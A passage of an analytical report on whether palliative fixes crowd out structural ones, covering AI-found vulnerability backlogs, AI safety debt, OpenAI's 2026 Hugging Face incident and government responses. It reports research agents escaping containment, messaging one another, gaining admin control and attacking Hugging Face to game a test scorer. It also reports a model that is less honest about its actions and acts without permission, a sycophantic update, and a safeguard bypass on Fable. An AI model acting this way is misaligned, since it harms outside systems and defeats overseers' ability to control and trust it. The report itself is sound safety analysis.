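| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled while the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and the projects patched about three. At that rate, the projects would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

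VulnCheck's critical *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them between early September and early November. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 counts the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which a project has released a fix, whether or not anyone replied to the report. The larger figure better measures how many flaws remain. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models are useful.

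Some reports in the backlog do not describe real vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's confirmation rate of 94.2% covers only findings that outside security firms had checked, about 17% of the total. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that asked for everything. Someone has to spend time ruling out the false reports, and that time is part of the work of patching.

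This is why the fourth row of the invented table may be more realistic than the third. AI can write patches. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that customers of one Anthropic product patched 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day across the open-source projects. The article also reports that some open-source developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The comparison is rough because the flaws were not the same, but it suggests that too few people have the time and authority to accept patches.

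A competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, gives some idea of what the computing costs. Seven teams entered fully automatic systems in the 2025 final. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and that the scored software contained 63 known flaws, most of them planted. A team that spent its whole budget and patched all 63 would have paid about $2,100 per flaw, excluding the cost of building the system and getting patches to users.

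### Whether the surge displaces structural work

More reports make structural work more worthwhile but leave less time for it. The June forecast was that the people who maintain code would face roughly twice as much work, while those who install patches on live systems would see little change, because they can concentrate on the few flaws attackers are likely to use. The maintainers are also the people who could rewrite the code, which the forecast described as a chance to remove whole categories of weakness at the root. But a maintainer who spends every evening checking reports is in much the same position as the engineers in Repenning's model, who gave up early work to repair errors.

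Deadlines could push maintainers further towards quick patches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will wait 30 days, instead of 90, before publishing serious flaws it has reported, because another model will increasingly find the same flaw. A maintainer can often write a patch in 30 days but can rarely redesign a component. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that can be fixed only by changing a specification, such as the rules for an internet protocol. That exception does not obviously cover a maintainer who could patch a flaw now but would prefer to replace the code that keeps producing such flaws.

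Nobody has yet shown that the surge has reduced structural work. A researcher could test this by comparing projects that received many AI reports with similar projects that received few, to see whether the first group wrote less of their new code in memory-safe languages. The researcher would need to account for age and size, because Anthropic's models may find more flaws in large, old projects that were already slow to change.

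How much harm the backlog does is also uncertain. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit a stable share of vulnerabilities, about 1.4%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar rate for flaws found with AI in the first half of 2026, 14 of 1,061. Even if the share is stable, the number of exploited flaws rises with the total. Applied to the annual totals, 1.4% would mean about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026. But the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws had shown no increase by July, so part of the difference may come from how each organisation counts.

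### Where AI systems depart from ordinary software

An AI model is software, but several of its costs are more like those of a building. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that its developer set through training, so the developer can't fix a fault by correcting a single line of code, as a programmer can in other software. Changing what the model has learned usually requires more training, followed by new tests to see what else changed.

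Developers also replace models quickly. Suppose retraining a model costs $50 million and saves $60 million a year in monitoring and incident costs, so that it pays for itself in ten months. A developer that plans to replace the model after six months would lose money on the retraining unless the same fix also improved the next model. A structural fix is therefore much more valuable if it is a method developers can reuse on later models.

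The costs of palliative measures differ too, because a patch costs almost nothing once it is installed, but a developer that monitors its model pays every time the model runs. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in 2026 while it had paused some training. Its system inspects the model's internal activity at every step of its output and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and visible reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

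Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year running such models and another $100 million monitoring them. A $300 million structural fix that made the monitoring unnecessary would pay for itself in three years. If use doubled every year, monitoring would cost $100 million in the first year and $200 million in the second, so the fix would pay for itself in two. Like the monthly bill for a waking watch, this recurring cost gives the developer a continuing reason to replace the monitoring. A cheap filter that the developer installs once and then forgets about would give it no such reason, even if the filter left more risk.

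A structural fix saves the costs of monitoring only if the developer can safely switch the monitoring off. A building inspector can check that new cladding does not burn, but nobody can confirm as reliably that a model is safe. A cautious developer might therefore pay for both the structural fix and continued monitoring.

Google could move to Rust because Rust already existed, but sometimes nobody knows what the structural fix is. If a research programme costs £20 million and has a one-in-four chance of producing a fix, the expected cost of a success is £80 million, assuming that developers can keep trying at the same odds. Every payback time in the invented example with a £20 million rewrite would then be four times as long. A developer that relies on monitoring while no fix is known has none to put off, but the monitoring may still displace investment if it leads the developer to do less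 research than it otherwise would.

Whether a developer can fix a model after release depends on how it released the model. If people use the model through the developer's own computers, one update changes it for everyone. But once the developer has published the weights, anyone may have kept a copy that the developer can't correct or recall. Those users can decline to install a patch or a structural fix, so the safety work on such a model has to come before the release.

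### AI safety debt

Programmers use the term *technical debt* for the future cost of a shortcut. The principal is the cost of doing the work properly, and the interest is the extra work the shortcut causes until that work is done. In 2026 Wallich and Douglas applied this idea to AI safety. They describe *AI safety debt* in terms of principal, interest and exposure, with a "debt card" for each debt.

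A developer might rely on monitoring because it can't yet make a model reliably safe. The principal would be the cost of finding and applying the structural fix. The interest would include the extra 20% of computing and the time staff spend on false alarms. The exposure would be the harm the model could do if the monitoring failed. Writing these down leaves a record of what the developer has put off, much like the completion dates OSHA recommends for interim controls.

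Wallich and Douglas also propose a test of whether a debt is containable:

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

OpenAI's targets illustrate the test. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If a model would need three hours to do serious harm, this leaves two hours to spare. This timescale is plausible because Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's agents took hours to break into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. But the first 30 minutes begin only when the system detects something. If detection took two and a half hours, the response would come half an hour too late.

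A debt can also stop being containable when the debtor has changed nothing. The average time attackers took to exploit a vulnerability fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 in 2026, according to an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future quoted in Business Standard. Suppose a company needs 12 hours to learn of a flaw and 36 to install the patch. Its 48-hour response was faster than the average attack in 2025 but too slow in 2026.

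Using an average makes the test too lenient, because many attacks come sooner. If the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 72 hours, about 49% of exploited flaws would be attacked within 48 hours, even though the company passes. With an average of 24 hours, the figure is 86%. A stricter test would use the fastest attack the company needs to withstand.

The test can also give a different result from the break-even formula. A developer that has published a dangerous model's weights may pay nothing a year to leave things as they are, so on cost alone it would never have a reason to act. But it cannot respond to misuse of copies it does not control, so the debt fails the test however quickly the developer detects the harm.

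## How AI developers responded to incidents in 2025 and 2026

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can often undo a bad change within a day by restoring the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday staff could see the problem, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

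OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the release of a sycophantic model update to problems in both training and review. In training, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. The review before release had no test for sycophancy. A small user trial went well, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

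Restoring the old version of GPT‑4o was palliative, because it left the training method and the review process as they were. OpenAI promised structural changes to both. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, said the company would refine its core training techniques. Four days after the rollback began, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials went well.

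Outsiders can check only some of these promises. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, published in August 2025, included results from a sycophancy test. Evidence on the promise to block releases came later, in September 2026, when the company withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. But OpenAI had been through much worse incidents by then, so the 2025 promise may have had little to do with that decision. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight the company now gives to hands-on testers, and its plan to use volunteers "in some cases" is too vague for the company to break.

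The rollback doesn't seem to have crowded out this work. Without an earlier version to restore, OpenAI would have had to repair the new one in a hurry, and it might only have added more instructions.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In May 2026 OpenAI was using *reinforcement learning* to train several research models that it did not intend to release. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The models worked as agents, and on many tasks they were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began leaving messages for one another in mid-May, and some had reached the internet by May 26. An internal team noticed both behaviours around that time.

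The messages continued through June. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The leaders of this response did not know about the messages or did not grasp their importance. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

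Containment failed again the next day, and between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on July 20, after an alert on July 19.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the technical report uses "could" instead of "should". Unlike "should", "could" doesn't admit an error and leaves open whether the decisions were reasonable at the time.

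An outside investigation did not settle this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behaviour together, but OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had already warned more generally that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating without human knowledge, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June.

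The July repair let OpenAI resume testing after two days, much as the revised flight manual let the 737 MAX keep flying. Without it, the company would probably have paused the tests for longer, and someone might have asked what the agents had been doing since May. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign critical of OpenAI, questions the speed of this restart, among other decisions. But OpenAI's account mentions no alignment work that the company had planned for July and then dropped. As with the MAX, the weak palliative seems to have displaced a stronger one, in this case a longer pause, along with an earlier investigation.

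### The pauses and what followed them

On July 20 OpenAI stopped the cybersecurity test and halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored some of this work under tighter limits. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a further two-week pause, this time in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were *aligned*, meaning they behave as their developers intend.

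The break-in was only one reason for these steps. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Its policy required it to slow development at that level until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company describes the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Some of the slowdown would therefore probably have happened without the break-in.

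On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training that was not supposed to have live internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until October 1. It now trains them on a stored copy of the web, with no live connection. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made a similar change two weeks before OpenAI announced its own.

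GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

By November OpenAI had turned these decisions into a general procedure, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The procedure divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and release to others, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also writes *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Its goal is to work towards the full rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

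### Weak containment or poorly aligned models

Whether these measures were palliative or structural depends on what caused the break-in. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much an alignment failure as a security failure, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

There is good evidence that alignment failed. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which can make cheating more common, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* explains. The agents also kept working on tasks that may have been impossible. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could get credit they had not properly earned.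 Some agents refused to take part.

But better safeguards around the same models would also have helped. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitoring. Alerts also help only if staff act on them, and on June 27 the on-call staff had received one and let the test continue. Slow response is a third possible cause, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) ranks it first.

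The table classifies OpenAI's measures against the first two causes.

| Measure | Cause: weak containment | Cause: poorly aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and restart in July | Palliative | Palliative |
| Pauses in August and September | Palliative | Palliative |
| Rebuilt research systems, no live internet in training | Structural | Palliative |
| Wider monitoring | Palliative | Palliative |
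| Training that rewards models for stopping safely | Palliative | Structural |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | No effect | Palliative |
| Safety cases and staged reviews | Structural | Depends on what follows a failed review |

The July repair closed particular gaps but kept the design that had produced them, and a pause prevents harm only while it lasts. OpenAI later changed the design itself, rebuilding the systems so that one compromised service would not be enough to let a model out. This does not improve alignment, because a model that would misuse an internet connection is still just as likely to do so the next time it has one.

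OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training. Models will score better for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping, and new training tasks will teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If this works, it will change the behaviour itself, and fewer agents will try to escape containment. That would make weak containment less dangerous without repairing it.

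Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra protected users from that model but did not improve it. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning. That would be a structural response only if the new training removes the fault. Similarly, a developer can respond to a failed safety review by changing how it trains models, or by waiting for the next model and hoping that it passes.

A developer's view of what caused an incident also determines how much work it thinks is left. Anthropic's models had also attacked outside systems during testing. In a letter to Congress, the company first described these incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it later walked this back. If misconfiguration had been the whole cause, correcting the settings would have been a complete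 structural fix, and no alignment work would have been needed.

### Whether the September lapse was a recurrence

The September agent got out through a different gap from the one in July, but weak containment was again at fault. After July, OpenAI had cut back its research systems' connections to the outside but kept some for purposes such as logging. During the September pause, it set its own models to attack these systems. The models found vulnerabilities in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, and had not tested that assumption hard enough.

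It was also a repeated alignment failure. In May, July and September, agents that were stuck on a task exceeded their permissions to find help. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said its training already penalised this behaviour correctly. The lapse shows that the penalty was not enough to rely on, though it may still have made the behaviour much rarer. OpenAI abandoned that model and planned a new training run with additional alignment measures.

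The response had improved since the summer, but it was still too slow. In September staff took about two and a half hours, five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether it was supposed to stop. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control would have made little difference in September if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

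It is unclear how many recurrences there have been. The number of known incidents can rise when a company looks harder for them, even if the true number is falling. OpenAI's later analysis found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. In August, a review of past activity also found a June intrusion into an Australian government health portal.

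### Where the staff and computing power went

OpenAI says it redirected staff to "security, safety, and alignment" during the August pause. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "adding resources", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Neither statement shows how the effort was divided between alignment and containment. The first would still be true if, for example, 50 people moved and 45 of them went to rebuild the research systems.

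OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the allocation of computing power changed after OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems on August 7. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models' share of the computing power in the analysis fell from about a quarter to about 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%.

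The restriction therefore moved research to other models without reducing it much. OpenAI sorted the computing by model, not purpose, so it is unclear whether alignment research lost out. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the Astra-class computing went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements, but this category also combines the two kinds of work.

There is more direct evidence that containment delayed some alignment research. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, which implies that some of it had been waiting too. Moving this work first limited the delay, but alignment researchers who needed Astra could not have continued as before. Monitoring also uses computing power that these researchers might otherwise have had.

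The stricter rules also delayed releases. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, and it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after OpenAI withheld 6.1. Seven weeks is enough time for more training and testing, but it is a short time to invent a new way to align models.

thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and that the company dismissed three safety researchers. Robinson objected to the company's culture and to a lack of care across the industry. His criticism is serious, but it is not evidence that containment work had taken people or money from alignment.

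### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed that judgement in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

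METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, METR had found the evidence in an earlier report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, though it wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

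In the residual-risk model, a low risk of this kind means that *L*, the loss before any fix, is still small. It is not evidence that either containment or alignment works, and *L* can grow quickly. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

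Suppose a developer's expected loss from misaligned models is $10 million a year and doubles every six months. An alignment method that costs $20 million a year and removes 80% of the loss would not pay for itself now, but it would within a year. If the method takes two years to develop, a developer that doesn't start until the method is worth the money will get it two years late. Containment can make developers more likely to wait, because it keeps the visible losses small while capabilities grow.

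### Two readings of OpenAI's year

On one reading, the pauses allowed deeper change. Before July 20, OpenAI patched a service and carried on. After it paused, it investigated how training had encouraged the agents' behaviour, began to change what it rewarded and required more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. Containment may have made some of this work possible, because researchers need a safe place to run a misaligned model to study it. OpenAI also has a reason to continue this work. A model in training can do without the live internet, but staff and customers want to use it with their own files, tools and accounts, and the company expects to depend more on alignment as a model gains access to them.

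The other interpretation is that containment drew effort away from alignment. OpenAI's conditions for ending the September pause support this. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own systems to look for others. Neither condition required its models to be better aligned, although the September agent had misbehaved in much the same way as those in July. In November the company wrote that it relied heavily on security and isolation during research because it could not yet fully rely on alignment. This is a sensible precaution, but it also creates an AI safety debt by leaving alignment work for later, and each month that containment succeeds makes that work easier to postpone.

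The public evidence fits both readings, and both effects may have occurred. Suppose OpenAI had 100 people working on alignment and 50 on containment in June, and 120 and 150 in December. Alignment would have gained 20 people while its share of the combined staff fell from 67% to 44%. Whether containment crowded out alignment depends on how many people would have worked on alignment otherwise. If OpenAI had already planned to have 120 by December, containment probably displaced nobody. If it had planned to have 150, the missing 30 would need an explanation. Pressure from investigators and lawmakers could also have raised both numbers without one increase causing the other.

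Several internal records would help to decide between the readings.

| Record | Would suggest that the pauses made room | Would suggest that containment displaced alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff assignments and hiring plans from before July 20 | Alignment teams grew faster than planned | Alignment staff moved to containment and did not return |
| Computing by purpose, week by week | Alignment research received computing that the pauses had freed | Other research received it while alignment work waited |
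| Alignment projects awaiting secure systems | Short waits, then more experiments than before | Long waits or cancelled projects |
| Minutes of decisions to restart training | Managers delayed a restart because of alignment results | Managers treated stronger containment as a reason to accept poor alignment results |

OpenAI would also need to show that its alignment work had changed the models. It could give old and new models the same impossible tasks under the same containment, and count how often each tried to exceed its permissions. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes one method: researchers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. If the behaviour disappeared when they removed the tasks that had rewarded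 cheating, OpenAI would have good reason to think it was working on the right cause.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may receive training data, unfinished models and access to monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

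According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But the assignments OpenAI has announced concern models and safeguards, not staffing or budgets. The assessors may learn whether alignment improved without learning whether it would have improved more if OpenAI had spent less on containment.

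## How governments responded to AI incidents

By the end of September 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California had enacted two laws on checking AI systems. Senate negotiations over a federal law had stalled, and the leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

Political scientists call a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem a *focusing event*. In *After Disaster*, Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some of them change policy. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a focusing event can reveal future harms, mobilise people and open a "window of opportunity" for reform.

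If the opportunity to legislate after an incident is brief, a quick measure might use it up. Legislative time is limited, and the public may lose interest before lawmakers return to the subject. Deegan (2003), in *Extreme Event Agenda Setting and Decision Making*, writes that policy after extreme events often focuses on response and relief instead of mitigation and preparedness. Surminski and co-authors found that demands for immediate action constrained policymakers in New York City after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and that how much change follows such an event may depend heavily on earlier planning.

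But a policy window can also close without any action, in which case no quick measure has displaced deeper reform. It can also lead to the wrong reform. According to Birkland (2018), the idea that focusing events speed up policies that address the real problem is appealing but not obviously right.

The Hugging Face break-in is an imperfect example of a focusing event. Under Birkland's full definition, the public and officials learn of the event at almost the same time, and pressure on Congress should follow quickly. OpenAI disclosed its role in July, but the rush to legislate came in September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and covers AI risk, says the break-in and the resignation together did the most to build support in Congress.

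### The record from June to December

The table lists the main government measures and proposals of 2026, including some that came before the break-in.

| Date | Measure | Kind | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Emergency measure | Access restored after two weeks; the government kept the power |
| June | Presidential order on testing advanced models | Voluntary scheme, at least in name | Signed in June |
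| July | Industry-funded standards body | Voluntary at first | Proposed, with a target of opening by the end of the year |
| August | EU enforcement powers over general-purpose AI | Binding law | In force; formal investigations planned |
| September 9 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding law | Signed |
| September | Senate duty of care | Proposed law | Stalled |
| September 29 | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary scheme | Signed; still voluntary |
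| November 9 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Voluntary scheme | Signed by six countries and ten companies |
| November 18 | California's further recommendations | Proposals for binding law | Published |

### The Fable shutdown and the first voluntary schemes

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, according to TechCentral. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a program's code and fix the flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case produced code to exploit them. Anthropic objected that weaker rival models could do the same, but it had to disable both models worldwide overnight.

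The shutdown was palliative because it kept people away from the models without changing how Anthropic builds or tests them. It also seems to have made the industry more eager for permanent rules. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, compares AI companies to cryptocurrency firms, which came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable government action. This is a form of crowding in, although the companies wanted protection from another sudden shutdown, not necessarily stricter safety rules.

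Trump's order on voluntary testing came in the same month. Hyperdimensional argues that it created a licensing system in practice, because the government withdrew Fable and then had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Nobody knew what standard a model had to meet.

The order briefly disrupted work on legislation. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* calls it "another wrench in the works" for a deal in Congress, and Senator Mike Rounds asked for a few days to put things back together. But the reporters already doubted that Congress would reach a deal, and senators were negotiating seriously by September.

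In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the organisation that polices Wall Street brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it and voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, companies would have to pass them to sell a model in the United States. The voluntary stage would therefore be temporary, but the proposal set no date for ending it.

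The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI supported the idea, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, warned that a process limited to companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". He was predicting crowding out before anyone could know whether the body would cause it.

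### How the Senate proposal stalled

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the bill would create a *duty of care* requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and to stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

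The bill had little time because the House planned to sit for only one week before the November 3 elections. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that on September 14 Trump called existing powers adequate, suggesting he might not sign a bill. Two days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the elections as essentially gone.

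Early on September 29, the same reporters wrote that the talks had stalled (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the parties had not agreed on a bill. Trump and the companies signed their accord later that day.

Under the accord, companies are supposed to control risks internally, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. The accord has no legal force, but it leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law "over time".

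Also on September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a stricter bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the formal vote but fails if any senator objects. The bill would have created a safety board with enforceable technical standards and given the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he thought the bill gave the board too much authority, wanted federal rules to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against acting hastily during a race with China. He is not reported to have mentioned the accord.

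House Speaker Mike Johnson came closer to treating the accord as a substitute for legislation. He praised the companies' commitments but declined to promise a law. However, he blamed the lack of a law on the difficulty of reaching consensus and the speed of the technology (Speaker of the House Mike Johnson, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*). He had also said on September 13 that Congress would not take the lead (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*), so the accord gave him support for a position he already held.

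The talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, which is further evidence that the accord wasn't the cause. But Johnson said he had pushed for the White House meeting for weeks, and some lawmakers may have been waiting for its outcome. Similarly, a regulator in Egorov and Harstad's model can delay because it expects firms to act, even if they haven't done anything yet.

In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. She also calls it a change of direction, because administration officials had distrusted outside evaluators. Trump's former adviser David Sacks had dismissed their work as "pseudoscience". If companies get used to independent audits and the president supports them, a law requiring audits may become easier to pass.

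The accord was still voluntary on December 4, and Democrats planned to legislate after taking control of Congress in January, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). One House proposal has become stricter since the accord. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. The Democrats' election victory is a more obvious reason for the change than the accord.

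### California, Europe and the Paris Call

California acted before the accord. On September 8, OpenAI dropped its opposition to four state bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them the next day. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Both laws set up institutions that could outlast any single incident, though a register of auditors does not by itself make a model safer.

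The recommendations Newsom released on November 18 go further. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage of training and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The official announcement, as carried by Random Lengths News, contrasts these plans with Washington's decision to leave companies to police themselves, using a voluntary scheme as an argument for binding law. But Newsom had commissioned the recommendations in September, so California might have produced the same ones without the accord.

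A federal law could undo some of this work. The Senate proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own rules on certain risks, so a weak federal duty could have replaced a stronger state one. Someone who tracked only whether Congress passed a binding law would count this replacement as progress.

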